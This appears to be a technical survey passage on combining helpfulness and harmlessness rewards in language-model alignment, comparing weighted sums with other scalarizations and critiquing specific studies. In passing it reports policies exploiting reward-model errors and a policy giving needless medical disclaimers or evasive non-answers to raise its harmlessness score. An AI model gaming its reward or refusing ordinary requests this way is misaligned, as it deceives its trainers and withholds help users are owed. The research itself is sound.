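Suppose a user's satisfaction, or utility, equals the lower of two scores, helpfulness and harmlessness. A developer can apply this rule to a policy's average scores, or apply it to each response and average the results.

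| Policy | Utility of the average rewards | Average utility of the responses |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss between A and B | 0.50 | 0 |
| Always C | 0.45 | 0.45 |

Peng, Tian and Fain (2023) study the second quantity, which they call expected scalarized return, in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Nonlinear Preferences*. The two calculations always agree when utility is a weighted sum, so the distinction is easy to overlook.

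Weighted sums are enough in principle if the goal is to maximize a utility of the average rewards. Any utility that rises with every average reward is highest somewhere on the Pareto front, and if the front is convex, some weights make that point optimal. Park and colleagues use this to maximize the lowest average reward. They show that the best achievable weighted sum is a convex function of the weights, so an algorithm can search for the weights that minimize it. In the running example without a KL penalty, the best sum is the larger of $w$ and $1-w$. It is smallest at $w = 0.5$, where it equals the highest value that the lower average can reach, 0.5. A KL penalty would break the tie at that weight, as before.

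Averages are appropriate when variation between answers does little harm. If the rewards are for humor and brevity, users may be happy with some funny answers and some short ones. Averages are a poor guide when a single bad answer can do serious harm, as with a question about the safe dose of a drug, because a very helpful answer to one patient does not make up for a dangerous answer to another.

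To favor balanced answers, the developer can apply the utility to each response's scores before averaging. This gives an ordinary reward, so the rest of the training pipeline stays the same. If the reward is the lower of the two scores, A and B each get 0 and C gets 0.45. At β = 0.1, starting from equal probabilities, the trained policy gives C 97.8% of the time. Evaluation should also assess each response before averaging, for example by measuring the share of responses that score at least 0.4 on both rewards. That share is 100% for C and zero for the coin toss.

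## Are the fronts measured in alignment experiments convex?

A measured front consists of the average scores of a few trained models, so its shape depends on both how well training went and what scores are attainable. Researchers usually judge the shape from a plot, but a short calculation is more reliable.

### The chord test

Suppose three models have average helpfulness and harmlessness of (0.2, 0.8), (0.5, 0.45) and (0.8, 0.2). The chord, or straight line, between the outer two passes through (0.5, 0.5), so the middle model lies 0.05 below it. In general, let model $m$ have a helpfulness between those of $a$ and $b$, and let the subscripts 1 and 2 stand for helpfulness and harmlessness:

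$$t = \frac{m_1-a_1}{b_1-a_1}, \qquad \text{gap} = (1-t)\,a_2 + t\,b_2 - m_2$$

A positive gap means that $m$ lies in a dent in the front. With three or more rewards, $m$ lies in a dent if some mixture of the other models beats it on every reward.

The gap needs an error estimate. In the example, the two rewards add up to 1 for each outer model and 0.95 for the middle one, so the gap is 0.05. If this total has a standard deviation of 0.4 across responses, and each model answers its own set of $n$ prompts, the standard error of the gap is $0.4\sqrt{1.5/n}$. With 100 prompts per model, that is 0.049, too large to tell the dent from a straight line, but with 2,000 it falls to 0.011, which is small enough. Giving all three models the same prompts usually reduces the error further. However, adding prompts doesn't show how much the results would vary if the developer repeated the training.

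On a front with eleven models, any of the nine inner models can form a dent by falling below the line between its two neighbors. If the true front is straight, each one does so about half the time by chance, so a plot will almost always have some dents.

A real dent in the front doesn't limit the average rewards that are attainable, because sending each request at random to one of the two models on either side of the dent can reach any point on the straight line between them. The dent shows that training fell short or that the model family can't represent the better policy. A model in the middle can also fall below the line because it stayed closer to the reference policy, so a fair test compares models with similar KL divergence from that policy.

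### What a plot without dents shows

A model that maximizes its weighted sum scores at least as high on that sum as any other model in the sweep, so it can't lie below a line segment joining two of them. (With a KL penalty, this applies to the penalized scores.) If every model in the sweep maximizes its own sum, the measured front looks convex even if the model family's full front has a dent, which would appear only as a stretch with no models in it. Jiang and colleagues show that evenly spaced weights can also leave nearly empty stretches on a front without dents, so a gap doesn't prove that there is a dent.

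To find out whether weighted sums miss anything, we need to compare the sweep's models with models from another method. Randomly routing prompts among the sweep's models may match or beat such a model on every average reward. If no random routing does, the new model has a higher weighted sum than every model in the sweep for some choice of weights. The sweep then missed it because training did not fully maximize the weighted sum or because the weights were too far apart. Neither result shows that weighted sums rule out better average rewards. The new model may still be useful to a developer who has to deploy a single model or wants every answer to be balanced.

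### Fronts that look convex

The figures quoted earlier from Wu and colleagues, for three relevance weights, are enough for a chord test. At the middle model's relevance of 51.3%, the chord between the outer two models passes through an accuracy of 81.8%, and the middle model had 81.6%. The front is therefore almost exactly straight in these two rewards, if we treat the percentages as averages over answers. On the third reward, completeness, the middle model scored 0.14, while a mixture of the outer two with the same relevance would average 0.04, so no mixture of those two beats the middle model on all three rewards.

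Many more fronts come from *Panacea*, the method that trains one model to take the weights as input. Zhong and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter Llama 1 and Llama 2 models for helpfulness and harmlessness with reinforcement learning, then scored each model at eleven weights. They judged from the plots that the fronts were smooth and convex, and for Llama 2 they saw this shape with three random seeds.

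Their plot of the front at successive stages of training suggests that dents can come from incomplete training. Harmlessness improved first and helpfulness later. Some weights initially gave dominated results, but these became fewer as training continued, and the front ended up broad and convex. A researcher who had stopped early might have wrongly blamed the weighted sum for the dents.

The design of the model family also affects the front. *Panacea* multiplies the user's weights by a factor learned for each weight matrix. When Zhong and colleagues replaced the learned factors with a fixed one, every value they tried between 1 and 0.00001 gave a much worse front.

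They also trained models for more than two qualities. One experiment added conciseness to helpfulness and harmlessness and tested 21 weight vectors. Others trained Llama 3 8B on chat styles such as humorous, formal and sycophantic, with 21 weight vectors for three styles, 56 for four, 126 for five and 715 for ten. In the style experiments, the model learned by imitating sample answers in each style instead of training on reward models, and the scores were its losses on held-out samples.

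Training a model to imitate sample answers should give convex fronts if the model is flexible enough. This is because the loss is the average negative log-probability of those answers, and a mixture of two models has a loss no higher than the average of their losses. With ten styles, nobody can check the front's shape by eye. Its hypervolume was 0.12, compared with 0.01 for averaging the parameters of single-style models, but a front can have a high hypervolume without being convex.

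### One model, two objectives

If useful models lie on a non-convex part of the front, training with Tchebycheff scalarization should find some that a weighted sum misses. Zhong and colleagues compared the two methods on helpfulness and harmlessness, using direct preference optimization with the same starting models, data and adapter design for both.

| Measure | Llama 1, weighted sum | Llama 1, Tchebycheff | Llama 2, weighted sum | Llama 2, Tchebycheff |
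|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypervolume (higher is better) | 0.322 | 0.317 | 0.337 | 0.334 |
| Average weighted score (higher is better) | 0.639 | 0.637 | 0.653 | 0.652 |
| Sparsity (lower is better) | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.36 | 0.53 |
| Spacing (lower is better) | 2.51 | 3.25 | 3.12 | 3.71 |

The weighted sum did slightly better on all eight comparisons. The second row favors it because that row measures what the weighted sum maximizes. The differences in hypervolume are at most 0.005, and the results table has no error estimates, so the two objectives probably produced equally good fronts. The weighted sum's results were more evenly spread, which is surprising because Tchebycheff weights should give finer control where a front is nearly flat.

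Averaging the parameters of single-reward models gave hypervolumes of 0.319 and 0.318. On Llama 1, *Panacea* with Tchebycheff scalarization had a slightly lower hypervolume than averaging did, although Zhong and colleagues write that their method always obtained better fronts.

The scores in this comparison are the share of labeled pairs in which training raised the probability of the preferred response by a larger factor than that of the rejected one. They measure how well the model ranks existing responses. This is a limitation for anyone training on reward models, because scoring the responses the model writes itself might give a different front.

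### A better score from another method

In *Evolutionary Soups*, Kong, Staab and colleagues (2026) look for the models that weighted sums supposedly miss. They train one expert per reward, each a separate adapter on the same Llama 2 7B model, and then freeze the experts. In each layer, a small gating network uses the model's internal state to set how much of each expert to use, so the mixture can change with the prompt and from layer to layer.

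They evolve the gating networks instead of training them on a weighted sum. The population has 20 networks for two rewards and 40 for three. In each generation, the algorithm combines and randomly alters the networks, scores them on fresh prompts, discards the dominated ones and keeps those that add the most hypervolume. When a user states a preference, the system picks whichever network in the final population best satisfies it.

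The three tasks were balancing helpfulness against safety, combining harmlessness, helpfulness and humor in an assistant, and summarizing news articles. Among methods that users can steer without retraining, *Evolutionary Soups* had the best hypervolume, weighted sum and Tchebycheff score on every task. Kong and colleagues report an improvement of about 20%. They treat the Tchebycheff score, which measures the largest weighted shortfall from the ideal point, as a sign that the method covers non-convex parts of the front.

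That inference is weak, because the shortfall also shrinks when a convex front moves outward. With equal weights and an ideal point of (1, 1), moving a model from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.6, 0.6) reduces its largest weighted shortfall from 0.25 to 0.20, a 20% improvement that doesn't require a dent. The method also had the best weighted sums among the steerable methods. Models in dents can't explain that result, because a front's highest weighted sum is always at a supported point.

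Part of the gain may come from how the system chooses a model. For each preference, it picks the best of up to 20 or 40 gating networks according to the score in question, while a competing method has only the one model it made for that preference. On a quarter-circle front, a weighted sum with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 is highest at (0.97, 0.24), where the Tchebycheff shortfall is 0.15. The best point for the Tchebycheff score is (0.87, 0.49), where the shortfall is 0.10, a third lower, even though the front is convex. In a separate test, Kong and colleagues found that using a user's preferences directly as merging coefficients lost up to 24.7% of the attainable utility. The effect of selection could be as large as the reported improvement.

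The gating networks are also more flexible than most of the competing methods, which use the same merging coefficients for every prompt and layer. A more flexible model family can move the whole front outward.

Kong and colleagues trained a separate policy for each of 11 or 21 weight vectors, which is a fairer test of weighted sums. On the helpfulness and safety task, *Evolutionary Soups* only matched these policies. On the assistant task, the separate policies covered the widest range and had better weighted sums, but they did badly where harmlessness was high. A dent in the front could explain this, but so could incomplete training.

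Kong and colleagues also compared evolution with training the gating network by gradient descent on a weighted sum. Gradient descent gave a lower, nearly straight front, which they attribute to non-convex regions that it cannot reach. But if the evolved models lie above a nearly straight front, they also have higher weighted sums, so gradient descent failed to maximize the weighted sum it was trained on. The gradient descent results come from another paper's method, which may differ in other ways too.

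In the one example with printed scores, the points bulge outward. For a request to hack a computer network, the answers chosen under three preferences scored (0.91, 0.18), (0.65, 0.74) and (0.30, 0.79) on helpfulness and safety. The middle answer refuses but suggests legitimate resources. Its safety score is 0.30 above the straight line between the other two points, which is at 0.44 for the same helpfulness. Equal weights would select the middle answer here, but one prompt isn't enough to establish the shape of the front.

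Kong and colleagues infer non-convexity from better scores and the general theorem, but do not measure it directly. Lu and colleagues, who change the weights during training, also rely on the theorem. Their plotted fronts connect checkpoints from the same training run, so the shapes partly reflect the order in which the model learned each skill.

### When favoring a reward doesn't help it

*A Tale of Two Problems* (Zhang, Oh and colleagues, 2026) reports that weighted sums gave irregular results on a different kind of task. Its algorithm learns how much weight to give each training dataset so that the resulting model does well on separate validation data. This is a bilevel problem because evaluating any set of dataset weights requires training a model with them. The five validation criteria are helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity.

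In each run, Zhang and colleagues gave one criterion a weight of 0.96 and the other four 0.01 each. With their Tchebycheff method, Llama 3.2 1B generally did better on the favored criterion. Two older bilevel algorithms that used a weighted sum did not reliably give their best result on a criterion when it was favored. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to language-model training being highly non-convex.

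A dent in the front can't explain this. Suppose two runs each reach the lowest possible weighted loss, one favoring verbosity and the other coherence. The first has a weighted loss no higher than the second's under its own weights, so

$$0.96\,(L_{\text{verb}} - L'_{\text{verb}}) \;\le\; 0.01 \sum_{\text{other four}} (L'_j - L_j)$$

where $L$ holds the first run's losses and $L'$ the second's. The run that favors verbosity can be worse on verbosity only if it gains at least 96 times as much on the other four criteria together. This holds for any shape of front. Large irregularities therefore mean that the algorithms stopped well short of the best solution, or that noise in the evaluation hid the difference.

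Non-convexity in the network's parameters could make an algorithm stop before it reaches the optimum, but that would be a problem with training rather than a limit on what weighted sums can select. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the objective, because Zhang and colleagues used one algorithm for Tchebycheff scalarization and two others for the weighted sum. They note that adapting those two to Tchebycheff scalarization is difficult. They repeated each experiment five times, so the difference in algorithms is a more likely explanation than chance alone.

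### Dents among individual responses

Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ParetoHqD*, found a non-convex part of a Pareto front where weighted sums fail, but that front consists of responses in a dataset, not policies. Their method scores existing responses with several reward models, keeps those on or near the Pareto front, and fine-tunes a Llama 2 7B model on about 100 examples for each preference. It picks the examples closest to a line in reward space that represents the preference. They also tested picking the examples with the highest weighted sum instead.

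The front was convex on the original data, a public set of helpful and harmless conversations. A smaller dataset with a dent in its front was then built to test the non-convex case. Weighted-sum selection chose no examples from the dent, as the theorem predicts, and the resulting models were less varied. This result matters for anyone who uses a weighted sum to select training examples.

We can infer little about policies trained on a weighted sum from the shape of the front in a dataset of responses. That front combines responses to different prompts, but a policy can't swap a hard prompt for an easier one. A reward model's scores also include an arbitrary offset for each prompt, which can move a response onto the front or off it. A policy can also mix responses from both ends of the front.

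In *ParetoHqD*'s main comparison, its method reached a hypervolume of 0.75, while separate policies trained with reinforcement learning on weighted sums reached 0.38. The weighted-sum sweep had only five policies, compared with eleven for *ParetoHqD*. Collapsed responses, which repeated a phrase more than three times or had fewer than five words, were a bigger problem. They made up 35% of the sweep's responses and 7% of *ParetoHqD*'s.

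Gu and colleagues suggest that weighted sums cause collapse by teaching conflicting patterns. Their own control experiment points to something else:

| Training | Collapsed responses |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B before training | 18.6% |
| Fine-tuning on the full dataset | 35.7% |
| About 100 examples chosen by weighted sum | 6.7% |
| About 100 examples chosen by preference direction | 6.1% |

With a small training set, choosing examples by weighted sum produced hardly any more collapse than choosing them by direction. Gu and colleagues call the second row a weighted-sum method, but it uses every example in the dataset, so the weights can't affect the selection. The reinforcement-learning policies also began with fine-tuning on the training set, and their collapse rate was almost the same as in the second row. Their collapse may have started during that fine-tuning, before any weighted sum of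 rewards affected them.

### How units can create a dent

The chord test only makes sense for scores that average under random routing. Zhang and colleagues plot 1/loss for each criterion so that higher is better. Taking the reciprocal doesn't change which models dominate others, but it can change the shape of the front.

| Model | Losses | 1/loss |
|---|---|---|
| A | (0.2, 0.8) | (5, 1.25) |
| B | (0.4, 0.4) | (2.5, 2.5) |
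| C | (0.8, 0.2) | (1.25, 5) |

Sending half of the requests to A and half to C gives average losses of (0.5, 0.5), so B is better than the mixture on both losses. On a plot of 1/loss, the mixture is at (2, 2), which is still below B. However, the straight line between A and C on that plot passes through (3.1, 3.1), so B appears to lie in a deep dent, even though no mixture of A and C reaches that line.

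Multiplying a reward by a positive constant or adding a constant to it never creates or removes a dent in the front. A transformation that rises more and more steeply, as 1/loss does when the loss falls, can create a dent. A transformation that rises less and less steeply, such as a logarithm, keeps a convex front convex and may remove a dent.

The points above apply to transforming average scores. If the developer instead transforms each response's score before averaging, the transformed score is a new reward. Random routing averages this reward too, so the chord test works, although different policies may now be optimal. The test also works for win rates against a fixed opponent, because a mixture of two models has the average of their win rates.

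### Who scores the models

Reinforcement-learning studies often plot the same rewards they used in training. This can distort the shape of the front, because the outer models in a sweep optimize a single reward hardest and are the most likely to exploit its errors. In the first example of this section, suppose that the reward models score each outer model 0.1 too high on its stronger quality and score the middle model correctly. The true averages are then (0.2, 0.7), (0.5, 0.45) and (0.7, 0.2). The chord between the outer models passes through (0.5, 0.4), so the middle model lies 0.05 above it instead of 0.05 below.

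Independent judges would help detect this. Kong and colleagues had a language model judge answers on the helpfulness and safety task, and reported that it agreed closely with the reward models. They left a full human evaluation to future work. The GPT-4 win rates for the seven fixed weights in the Safe RLHF experiments would suit a chord test, but Dai and colleagues published them only as a plot.

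The table lists the evidence on shape. For *ParetoHqD*, the shape is that of the responses in the dataset.

| Study | Objectives | Model | Points on the front | Uncertainty reported | Finding on shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues, reinforcement learning | Helpfulness, harmlessness | Llama 1 and 2, 7B | 11 weights | Three seeds for Llama 2 | Convex, judged from plots |
| Zhong and colleagues, imitation | 3 to 10 chat styles | Llama 3 8B | 21 to 715 weights | Single values in the results table | Convex according to the paper; impossible to plot for ten |
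| Kong and colleagues | 2 or 3 rewards | Llama 2 7B | Up to 20 or 40 evolved; 11 or 21 for other methods | Three seeds for two methods, one run for the rest | Non-convexity inferred from scores and the theorem |
| Zhang and colleagues | 5 validation criteria | Llama 3.2 1B | 5 weights | Five runs | Irregular for weighted sums; no measured dent |
| Gu and colleagues | Helpfulness, harmlessness | Llama 2 7B | Individual responses | Single values in the results table | Convex in the original data; dented in a subset built for the purpose |
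| Lu and colleagues | Accuracy, brevity, clarity | Qwen3-8B | Checkpoints from each run | Averages over each front | Non-convexity assumed from the theorem |

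## When does another way of combining rewards do better?

Varying the weights in a weighted sum can trace a whole Pareto front of average rewards, but the sum can still train a policy to write bad answers, because a high score on one reward can offset a very low score on another within the same response. Changing the weights changes how much of one reward is needed to offset a loss in another, but it doesn't prevent the offsetting.

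Wang and colleagues give an example with two responses, two qualities, and a reference response for each quality. Judges prefer the first response to the reference 90% of the time on both qualities. They prefer the second response to the reference 99% of the time on one quality but only 45% of the time on the other. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the first response scores 2.2 points above the reference on each quality, while the second scores 4.6 points above on one and 0.2 below on the other, so both total 4.4. Training on an equally weighted sum therefore favors neither response, although judges prefer the reference to the second response 55% of the time on one quality.

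Maura-Rivero and colleagues saw something similar in a policy they trained on the plain sum of a helpfulness and a harmlessness score. When a user asked for hot dog toppings other than ketchup and mustard, the policy suggested none. It wished the user a great day and said it was not a doctor and could not give medical advice. The researchers attribute such disclaimers to the policy inflating its harmlessness score.

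To prevent a response's high score on one reward from making up for a low score on another, a developer has to change how each response's scores are combined. Lagrangian methods, which enforce limits on average rewards, still allow this in individual responses, and so does Tchebycheff scalarization of the averages.

### Adding log-probabilities

Wang and colleagues first define a response as good on quality $i$ if a judge would prefer it to a reference response on that quality. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the probability of this is $\sigma(r_i(x,y) - r_i^{\text{ref}}(x))$, where σ is the sigmoid function and $r_i^{\text{ref}}(x)$ is the reference response's score.

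They then assume that, for a given prompt and response, the judgments on different qualities are independent. The probability that the response is good on every quality is then the product of the separate probabilities, and its logarithm is a sum:

$$u(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\left(r_i(x,y) - r_i^{\text{ref}}(x)\right)$$

Using $u$ as the reward in the closed-form solution gives

$$\pi^*(y|x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\; P(\text{good on every quality})^{1/\beta}$$

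At β = 1, this is Bayes' rule, and the trained policy is the reference policy conditioned on judges finding the response good on every criterion. A smaller β raises the probability of that judgment to a higher power, which favors the best responses more strongly.

In the example, the first response is good on both qualities with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the second with probability 0.45 × 0.99 ≈ 0.45. Training therefore multiplies the odds of the first response relative to the second by 1.8 at β = 1 and by nearly 400 at β = 0.1.

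The sum's accuracy depends on its assumptions. If some judges are lenient about everything, their judgments on the two qualities are correlated, and the first response could be good on both up to 90% of the time instead of 81%.

The log-sigmoid is steep for poor scores and almost flat for good ones. Raising a score from three points below the reference to the reference adds 2.36 to $u$, and raising it by another three points adds only 0.64. If a response is three points above the reference on helpfulness and three points below it on harmlessness, a small gain in harmlessness is worth 20 times as much as an equal gain in helpfulness.

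Subtracting the reference score and applying the log-sigmoid are both necessary. In a test on helpfulness alone, Wang and colleagues found that subtraction without the log-sigmoid made no difference, as expected, because a constant shared by all responses to a prompt cancels out. The log-sigmoid without subtraction did worse than the raw reward, probably because each prompt's scores have an arbitrary offset.

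The recipe has no weights, but the choice of references has a similar effect. Lowering the reference for one reward makes that reward level off sooner, so training concentrates on the others. The developer still has to decide what level of each quality is good enough.

### The helpfulness and harmlessness experiment

Wang and colleagues tested the recipe on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. They fitted a reward model with 220 million parameters to each set and trained a small PaLM 2 model with PPO on helpfulness prompts. The baseline was the raw sum

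$$w\, r_{\text{help}} + (1-w)\, r_{\text{harm}}$$

They tried nine values of $w$, from 0.1 to 0.9, and reported $w = 0.6$, which did best on their evaluation measure. They also varied the KL penalty for both methods. This is unusually careful tuning for a baseline in this literature.

A response counted as a success if a larger reward model, not used in training, scored it above the starting model's median on both helpfulness and harmlessness. The transformed sum had a higher success rate than the raw sum at every distance from the starting model. These results appear only in plots.

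The transformed sum's advantage probably has two sources. Close to the starting model, the policy has had little chance to exploit the reward models' errors. Wang and colleagues attribute the advantage there mainly to the transformation, which stops a high score on one reward from making up for a low score on the other. Policies trained on the transformed sum had more similar scores on the two rewards, while policies trained on the raw sum often scored very high on one and much lower on the other. Further from the starting model, the raw sum's success rate fell as the policy exploited the reward models' errors. The transformation also reduced this problem when Wang and colleagues trained on one reward at a time, so this part of the gain isn't specific to combining rewards.

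They also used the two sums to choose the best of up to 191 responses from the untrained starting model. The transformed sum did better here too. Because this involves no reinforcement learning, the difference can't come from one sum being easier to optimize than the other.

The success measure requires an adequate score on both qualities, which suits the transformed sum. The experiment provides little evidence for a developer who cares about average scores. The larger reward model also learned from the same comparisons as the two reward models used in training, so it may share their errors.

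### Steep penalties below a threshold

The transformation that Maura-Rivero and colleagues propose has a similar shape but a different origin. Economists often assume that each extra unit of a good adds less to a person's satisfaction than the one before, and that the first units matter enormously. The version that worked best in their experiments replaces a score $r$ with

$$T(r) = \begin{cases} \log(1 + r - \tau) & \text{if } r > \tau \\ k\,(r-\tau) & \text{if } r \le \tau \end{cases}$$

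where τ is the lowest satisfactory score and $k$ sets the penalty for falling short. They chose τ = 0 and $k$ = 2, and transformed only the harmlessness score. Suppose one response scores 4 for helpfulness and −2 for harmlessness, and another scores 1 for each. Both have a raw total of 2. After the transformation, the first totals 4 − 4 = 0 and the second 1 + 0.69 = 1.69.

They trained Gemma 2B, a Google model with 2 billion parameters, on the transformed reward and on the raw sum, and had a larger Gemma model compare the two policies' answers. Leaving out ties, the policy trained on the transformed reward won 75% of comparisons on harmlessness and 52% on helpfulness. More than half of the harmlessness comparisons were ties, so that policy won about 34% of all harmlessness comparisons and lost about 11%.

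The comparison with the weighted sum is uneven. Maura-Rivero and colleagues tried 24 settings of the transformation and kept the one with the highest average win rate, but the baseline was a single run with equal weights. A larger weight on harmlessness might have produced a similar gain. Their other runs also suggest that results vary a lot:

| Harmlessness score below zero | Harmlessness score above zero | Harmlessness wins | Helpfulness wins |
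|---|---|---|---|
| Doubled | Logarithm | 75% | 52% |
| Unchanged | Logarithm | 88% | 7% |
| Doubled | Unchanged | 65% | 60% |
| Constant added | Same constant added | 47–67% | 51–67% |

The last row covers three runs in which the transformation only added a constant to the raw score, so they should have tied with the baseline. They won up to 67% of comparisons, which suggests that training had not reached the best policy or was sensitive to small changes in the setup. The 75% is still higher, but the shape of the transformation may account for only a small part of it.

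The policy in the second row, trained without the extra penalty for harmful responses, evaded questions so often that it lost 93% of the helpfulness comparisons. This is also odd, because removing the penalty should make a policy less cautious.

Unlike the log-sigmoid recipe, this method uses the same threshold for every prompt. Maura-Rivero and colleagues see this as an advantage because it scales better, but the arbitrary offsets can make the same threshold strict on some prompts and lenient on others.

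### Square roots, products and gates

In the running example, a slight curvature is enough to favor a balanced response. A scores (1, 0), B scores (0, 1) and C scores (0.45, 0.45). If the developer takes the square root of each score before adding them with equal weights, A and B still total 0.5, but C totals 0.67. With square roots, C has the highest total for any weight on helpfulness between 0.33 and 0.67. With equal weights, raising the scores to any power below about 0.87 puts C first.

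A product goes further, because a score of zero on either reward makes the total zero. A and B get 0, and C gets 0.45 × 0.45 = 0.20. A gate is stricter still, and might count helpfulness only if harmlessness is at least 0.4. C then gets 0.45, and A and B get 0. The table shows the trained policy's probabilities at β = 0.1, starting from one third each.

| Combination | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
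| Weighted sum | 38% | 38% | 23% |
| Sum of square roots | 13% | 13% | 73% |
| Product | 10% | 10% | 79% |
| Gate at 0.4 | 1% | 1% | 98% |

Several developers have used combinations of this kind. Sparrow's reranking multiplied a preference score by a rule-following score, and Llama 2's switching rule is related to a gate. OpenAI's 2025 safe-completions training reportedly multiplies a helpfulness score by a safety score.

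These combinations need scores with a meaningful zero, which Bradley-Terry reward models don't provide. The product of two negative scores is positive, for example, so a response that does badly on both rewards could get a high combined reward. Transformations that are steep near zero also magnify errors in low scores. Under a square root, an error that moves a score from 0 to 0.01 has the same effect as an improvement from 0.81 to 1.

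Multiplying rewards can also leave the policy with little training signal. If the rewards are pass-or-fail, only a response that passes every check gets a nonzero reward. If there are two checks and one response in ten passes both, 43% of groups of eight will contain no response that passes both. Every response in such a group gets a reward of zero, so the group gives GRPO no training signal. A sum would still reward responses that pass one check.

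Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) compared sums and products of rewards in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*. They trained three small models on science questions, with rewards for a correct answer and for the required format. The product rewards exactly the answers that satisfy both, but on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, it raised the share of such answers for only one model, from 6.3% under the sum to 9.6%. For the other two, the share was lower under the product, falling from 21.2% to 11.2% and from 27.5% to 24.1%.

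### Combining gradients with GAPO

Another group of methods leaves the rewards as they are and combines their gradients. The best-known is the multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), which Jean-Antoine Désidéri described in 2012. With $g_i$ as the gradient of reward $i$, each step looks for the weights that make the combined gradient as short as possible:

$$\min_{\alpha} \left\| \sum_i \alpha_i g_i \right\|^2, \qquad \alpha_i \ge 0, \quad \sum_i \alpha_i = 1$$

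If the shortest combination isn't zero, a small enough step along it raises every reward. If it is zero, the policy is Pareto stationary.

Suppose the gradients of two rewards are perpendicular and have lengths 2 and 1. MGDA gives them weights 0.2 and 0.8, and the step raises both rewards by the same amount. The reward with the shorter gradient gets most of the weight, even if its gradient is short because the policy can barely improve that reward any further.

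Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization*, correct this by dividing each gradient by its length, raised to a power $p$, before looking for the shortest combination. In the example, the first reward then rises twice as fast as the second when $p$ = 1, and four times as fast when $p$ = 2. The method, GAPO, takes no weights from the developer. A variant called P-GAPO does, using the update

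$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta \sum_i \lambda_i \frac{g_i}{\|g_i\|}$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the developer's weight on reward $i$ and η is the learning rate. This amounts to a weighted sum whose weights, $\lambda_i/\|g_i\|$, change at every step. It makes the balance less dependent on the scale of the scores, but it no longer guarantees that every reward rises. To save memory, Li and colleagues use only the gradients of the network's last layer, so GAPO's own guarantee doesn't cover the rest of the network.

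They trained Mistral-7B for helpfulness and harmlessness with the published Safe RLHF reward and cost models, which also scored the results:

| Training | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 2.33 | 1.78 |
| Safe RLHF | 5.02 | 1.83 |
| Adaptive reward weights | 6.93 | 6.08 |
| MGDA | 7.34 | 5.94 |
| GAPO, $p$ = 1 | 7.48 | 7.92 |
| GAPO, $p$ = 2 | 7.67 | 6.81 |

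GAPO did best, but this comparison doesn't include a fixed weighted sum. Li and colleagues also suspect that the starting model was already close to meeting Safe RLHF's cost limit, which would make Safe RLHF a weak baseline here.

A comparison of P-GAPO with a weighted sum used weights on helpfulness of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. P-GAPO mostly did better at the two middle weights, and the weighted sum did slightly better at the two outer ones. The same weight has a different effect in each method, because the weighted sum applies it to raw scores and P-GAPO applies it to gradients of equal length. The results may therefore differ only because the weighted sum's four policies were further from the middle of the front. Testing more weights between 0.4 and 0.6 would have helped to settle this.

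### Updating on the smallest advantage

Calculating a separate gradient for each reward is expensive for large models. He and Maghsudi (2025), in *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models*, avoid it with a method called PAMA, which works on advantages instead of gradients. It first replaces every negative advantage with zero. It then looks for the weighted average of the advantages that is closest to zero, which is always the smallest one. The number that scales the update for a response is therefore

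$$\min_i\; \max(A_i, 0)$$

A response with advantages of 2 and 0.5 gets 0.5, and a response with advantages of 2 and −1 gets 0. Only responses that beat the baseline on every reward become more likely, so a high score on one reward can't make up for a low score on another. The scale of the scores still matters, but in the opposite way from a weighted sum, because the reward with the smallest spread usually has the smallest advantage and so determines the update.

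He and Maghsudi prove that PAMA converges to a Pareto stationary point, but their derivation leaves out the average over responses. The running example shows why this matters. If the policy gives A, B and C a third each, it averages 0.48 on both rewards. A and B each fall below that on one reward, and C, at 0.45, falls below it on both. If the rule applies to each response separately, as the formula suggests, all three get zero and training stops. Yet moving probability from C equally to A and B would raise both averages, so the policy isn't stationary. (A developer who wants balanced responses wouldn't want that change, but PAMA doesn't favor C either.)

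He and Maghsudi compared PAMA with a fixed weighted sum and a version of MGDA that needs less computation. They don't state the sum's weights or report a sweep over them. When they trained GPT-2 to write long, positive film reviews, PAMA scored higher than the sum on both rewards, with 2.32 compared with 1.62 for sentiment and 1.42 compared with 1.23 for length.

They also trained Llama 2 7B to give harmless answers that were as long as possible:

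| Method | Harmlessness | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper MGDA | −0.28 | 9.08 |
| Weighted sum | −0.13 | 5.35 |
| PAMA | 0.44 | 3.14 |

PAMA had the lowest length reward of the three methods here, although they describe it as consistently superior. No method beat another on both rewards. The length reward could rise as high as 29, so it may have influenced the sum far more than harmlessness did. Rescaling it or giving it a smaller weight might have given the weighted sum a trade-off like PAMA's. The experiment used only one random seed.

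### Mixing policies instead of rewards

Liang and colleagues argue that adding rewards forces conflicting goals to compete within each update. Their method, PRISM, trains a positive policy $\pi_k^+$ for each reward and one negative policy $\pi^-$ that learns to produce failures of every kind. To write a response, it combines them:

$$\pi^*(y|x) \;\propto\; \frac{\prod_k \pi_k^+(y|x)^{\alpha_k}}{\pi^-(y|x)^{\gamma}}, \qquad \sum_k \alpha_k - \gamma = 1$$

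The coefficients $\alpha_k$ set the trade-off, and a user can change them after training. The coefficient γ sets how strongly the method avoids failures. In practice, the method combines the policies' scores for each next token.

This method is closely related to mixing rewards, despite the paper's title. If γ is zero, the formula is the weighted geometric mean from multi-objective decoding, and its exact optimum is the same as for a weighted sum. Otherwise, the method differs from a weighted sum because the negative policy adds a penalty that grows when any one reward is low. To train the negative policy, Liang and colleagues pass each reward's advantage through a sigmoid and take the geometric mean of the results. Two advantages of 0 give 0.50, while advantages of 2 and −2 give 0.32, so the uneven response counts as more of a failure even though both pairs add up to zero.

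The positive policies are also not fully separate. All the policies share one network, and a short learned prefix determines which policy the network acts as. Updating the negative policy changes only its own prefix, but updating a positive policy changes the shared network, so conflicting rewards can still interfere with each other.

The table shows the share of science answers that were both correct and in the required format. GDPO again normalizes each reward before adding them.

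| Model | Test | Sum | GDPO | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | ScienceQA | 54.0% | 58.0% | 68.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | GPQA | 6.3% | 8.7% | 28.4% |
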